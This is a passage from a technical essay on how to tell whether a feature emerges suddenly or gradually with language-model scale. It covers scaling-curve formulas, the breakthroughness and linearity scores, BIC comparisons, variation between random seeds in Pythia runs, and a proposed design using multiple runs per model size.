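The location of an onset also depends on the level that counts as having the feature. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) gives the formula for a loss that falls smoothly as L∞ + C·x^(−α), where x is scale and L∞ is the floor. The loss reaches a chosen level ε at

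x = (C / (ε − L∞))^(1/α)

With α = 0.1, choosing a level 10% closer to the floor moves the onset to a scale 2.9 times as large. A difference in the exponent, the coefficient or the floor can also change which of two features appears first, and you can't tell from the order alone which of them differs.

### Scoring the shape

Srivastava and colleagues, who built BIG-Bench, proposed two scores in 2022 for the shape of a scaling curve. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the results in order of model size, the scores, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues restate them in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), are

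linearity = I / root mean square of the steps yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ

breakthroughness = I / root median square of the steps

I is the highest result minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes at the smaller of the two model sizes. One large step raises the mean of the squared steps but hardly affects their median, so a jump gives low linearity and high breakthroughness.

Without the 1.4B model, the example has steps of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, a linearity of 2.1 and a breakthroughness of 10. Adding that model raises linearity to 3.1 and lowers breakthroughness to 5.9, although the feature is the same. The formulas use only the order of the sizes and ignore the distances between them. They also ignore noise. AUROCs of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60 give a breakthroughness of 10 too, although the last value might be due to chance. With three sizes there are only two steps, whose median square equals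 their mean square, so the two scores are always identical and can't distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual climb in the three Llama models.

Segmented regression fits straight lines that meet at a bend. With one bend, the formula is

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂·max(0, x − ψ)

Here x is the logarithm of model size, ψ is the position of the bend, and β₂ is how much the slope changes there. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses this method to locate the onset of induction heads within each training run. For six combinations of batch size and text length, the onsets from three seeds were close enough to give tight 95% intervals. A training run can supply dozens of checkpoints for such a fit, but a model family rarely has more than ten sizes.

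A more flexible formula comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · Πᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Apart from the limit a, this curve is a chain of nearly straight segments on logarithmic axes. Break i lies at dᵢ, changes the slope by cᵢ, and is sharper the closer fᵢ is to zero. Caballero and colleagues call any curve with a break emergent, however gentle the break. Threshold emergence as defined here is much stricter, requiring a large change in slope and a small fᵢ.

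Estimating f requires measurements at model sizes inside the break. The middle 80% of the change in slope spans an 81^f-fold increase in size, which is 9-fold for f = 0.5 but only 1.6-fold for f = 0.1. Neighbouring Pythia models differ in size by more than 1.6-fold, except for 1B and 1.4B. A break with f = 0.1 could therefore fall almost entirely between two neighbouring sizes, and researchers couldn't then distinguish it from a perfectly sharp break.

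### Why three to five sizes seldom settle it

Testing how well a curve fits takes more model sizes than the curve has unknown constants. A straight line has two, a single step has three (two levels and a position), and a line with one bend has four. An S-shaped curve also has four if its floor and ceiling are unknown. The formula of Caballero and colleagues has six with one break and three more for each further break. With five sizes, the six-constant formula has more unknowns than data points, and the four-constant curves leave one point to test the fit.

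Researchers can compare such curves with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra constants:

BIC = −2 ln(likelihood) + k ln n

Here k is the number of constants, n is the number of data points, and a lower BIC is better. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016), which tests scaling in city data, treats a BIC advantage of up to 6 for the more complex model as inconclusive and a larger one as strong evidence for that model.

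Suppose every measurement in the example has a standard error of 0.05. Without the 1.4B model, a step from 0.05 to 0.95 misses each of the four points by only 0.05. The S-shaped curve fits them exactly but has one more constant, so its advantage is 4 − ln 4, or about 2.6, which is inconclusive. With the 1.4B model, the best step misses that point by 0.18 and the 410M point by 0.14, and the S-shaped curve's advantage rises to about 22, which settles the question. Adding a 12B model instead would have contributed almost nothing.

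OpenAI published GPT-3 results at eight model sizes, and Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to the seven smallest to predict the largest. This worked for some tasks, but they say many others would need considerably more than seven points because results vary so much between random seeds. In their experience, this variation is larger when results are plotted against model size than against the amount of training data.

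Model sizes well below a sharp break are often the least useful. Caballero and colleagues trained small models on four-digit addition with varying amounts of data, averaging over 1,000 seeds for each amount. The curve broke at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of it only after including runs with at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to about 415. Researchers who test more small models to forecast a sharp onset may therefore learn little until the models reach it.

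### Runs that learn a skill and runs that don't

The standard error of 0.05 covered only the measurement of one trained model. A second model of the same size might give a completely different result. Zhao and colleagues measured this by training or retraining many models that differed only in their seed:

| Task | Models | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Counting beyond the lengths seen in training | Small transformers of varying width or depth | 250 |
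| Adding longer numbers than in training | Small transformers of varying width or depth | 200 |
| Turning statements into questions | Transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| MMLU questions | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | 80 (an appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B model) |

On the addition task, models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As the models grew, the share of runs with over 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both rose mostly gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, and a study with one run per size will usually get a result close to the most common one.

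Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous measure instead of exact match, so exact-match scoring alone doesn't explain the split. They took the highest loss on any token of the right answer and averaged it over the test problems. Like exact match, though, this measure depends on the worst token. The MMLU experiment is a better check because the ordinary loss on the answers also formed more than one group, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001).

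In an experiment on MMLU, researchers replaced the last attention layer and the readout of a trained Qwen model with random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most of the 0.5B models scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, and above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or better. The 1.5B models already reached that level at 10%. Random guessing gives a score of 25%, so the split mostly separates models that answer in the right format from models that don't, and is weak evidence about what they know. Replacing one layer of a trained model is also only a rough substitute for training it again from scratch.

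A large model can lack a feature because it learned a competing rule, even if it had ample capacity for the right one. In the question task, a model has to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead of the main clause's gets this wrong. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, without applying either rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

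Zhao and colleagues find a real threshold in the addition task. No run of the smallest models succeeded, and a group of successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers when they varied depth, or at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs failed until the models were larger, so a study with one run per size would tend to overestimate the threshold.

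For a feature, the average strength at size N can be written as

average = p(N)·s(N) + (1 − p(N))·u(N)

where p is the share of runs that learn the feature, s is its average strength in those runs, and u is the average strength in the others. An average of 0.5 could mean that every run has the feature at half strength, or that half the runs have it at full strength and the rest lack it. The first would be gradual emergence in the models themselves. In the second case, the average can climb smoothly although no individual model has a faint version. Researchers can distinguish them only by looking at the results of separate runs.

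### What one run per size would show

Suppose 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of runs learn a feature at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size would get these results:

| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Absent, then present from the second size onwards | 14.6% |
| Absent, then present from the third size onwards | 34.0% |
| Absent, then present only at the fourth size | 22.7% |
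| Present at one size and absent at a larger one | 24.6% |
| Present at all four sizes or at none | 4.1% |

The chance of a single clean step is about 71%, although the underlying share rises gradually. If two teams each found a clean step, they would disagree about its location 63% of the time. Using the same seed number at every size wouldn't help, because a seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Among their counting models, they could pick one seed whose curve rose steadily and another whose curve jumped.

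Whether a small Pythia model learns a skill can also depend on its random seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M on a prompt that required continuing a repeated sequence. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do it, but all ten did at 160M and at 410M. Runs with different seeds learned it at different training steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed near zero and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

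To find out what had changed, they took the attention patterns that 16 heads had after the jump and imposed them on the same model one checkpoint earlier. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model seems to have performed worse mainly because it hadn't learned where to attend. The tasks are simple, and the main results use only one prompt for each, because the onset varies slightly between prompts. Still, the results show that the seed can determine whether a small Pythia model has a skill at all.

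Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so models with more heads are more likely to learn it. In their artificial tasks, adding heads sped up learning. If each head had a 0.5% chance, a model with 128 heads, such as Pythia-1B, would have a 47% chance of learning the pattern, and a model with 384 heads, such as Pythia-410M, would have an 85% chance. The larger model could therefore be less likely to learn such a feature. This is only a hypothesis, but it is another reason not to use parameter count as the only measure of model size.

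### Ten runs for small Pythia models, one for large ones

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra Pythia models at each of 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M, for ten runs per size including the originals. The 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B models still have one run each. The apparent thresholds for multiplication, between 1B and 2.8B, and for the binding feature, between 410M and 1B, both involve sizes with a single run. The existing runs therefore can't show whether these thresholds are due to chance variation between runs.

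Each new seed changes both the starting parameters and how documents are shuffled and packed into training sequences. The runs therefore show how much chance matters overall, but they can't separate the effect of the starting parameters from the effect of the text order.

Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds at each model size, except in two of the ten 410M runs. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, and their accuracy fell sharply. None of the smaller models had such outliers. If a study had only one 410M run, and it was one of these two, a feature could seem to weaken at 410M and recover at 1B.

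Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. After about step 10,000, κ was around 0.5. On four-option questions with chance agreement of 25%, two runs with that κ choose the same answer about 62% of the time, even if their overall accuracy is the same.

They also trained probes for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. Scores rose with model size, and the curves of scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. This is good evidence that broad properties, which models of every size represent to some extent, improve gradually. We can't infer from it how a rare feature behaves, because each probe covers thousands of words, and gains and losses on individual words can cancel out.

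Michaelov and colleagues found similar curves across seeds, but those curves have the same limitation, so stable averages don't contradict the split results of Zhao and colleagues.

### A workable design

Researchers can start with the existing Pythia models and find the two neighboring sizes between which a feature seems to appear. If both sizes are 410M parameters or smaller, ten runs per size are already available to test without new training. If either is larger, researchers have to train models at sizes between the two.

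For a jump between 410M and 1.4B, the new models could all have 24 layers, as the 410M and 1.4B models do, and differ only in width and number of heads. With seven sizes from 410M to 1.4B, each about 1.23 times as large as the last, about five would fall inside a rise as steep as the one in the first example. Ten runs at each size would take about as much computation as training Pythia-12B five times. If the feature forms early, the runs could be stopped early to save computation, provided that they all follow the same learning-rate schedule.

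Using fewer seeds saves money but leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often the feature appears. If none of three runs has the feature, the true share could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. If none of ten has it, the limit falls to 26%. If three of ten have it, the true share could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Fitting one curve to all the sizes helps because every run contributes to the estimate. If the share of runs with the feature follows an S-shaped curve as steep as the earlier curve and centred in the range, ten runs at each of the seven sizes would locate its midpoint to within about 15%, and three runs at each size to within about 30%.

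Researchers should report the feature's continuous strength in every run, not just an average or whether each run passed a cutoff. If the feature strengthens across all the runs together as model size increases, it emerges gradually. If the runs split into a weak group and a strong group, and the proportions shift as model size increases, the onset is sudden but the size at which it happens depends partly on chance. If nearly every run changes between the same two sizes, the feature is better described as emerging at a threshold. Researchers should also compare the runs at equal loss.

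Each model needs a planted weak signal as a positive control, to measure the detection limit of the probe or dictionary. If the limit is 0.8 standard deviations in the 410M models and 0.3 in the 1B models, a feature with a true strength of 0.5 in both would seem to appear at 1B. If the limit is 0.3 in both, failing to detect the feature at 410M is much better evidence that it is weaker there.

Researchers fitting the curve should check the errors along the rise separately. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) warns that an error averaged over the whole range mostly measures the fit on the flat part and barely reflects the fit on the rise.

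A study should report the onset as an interval. One way to get it is to resample the runs at each size with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the fitted midpoints. If no run at 620M has the feature and every run at 760M does, resampling will always give the same result, and the fit may produce a misleadingly exact midpoint. In that case, the study should report the whole gap from 620M to 760M as the onset. With ten runs at each size, up to a quarter of models at 620M could still have the feature, and up to a quarter at 760M could lack it.
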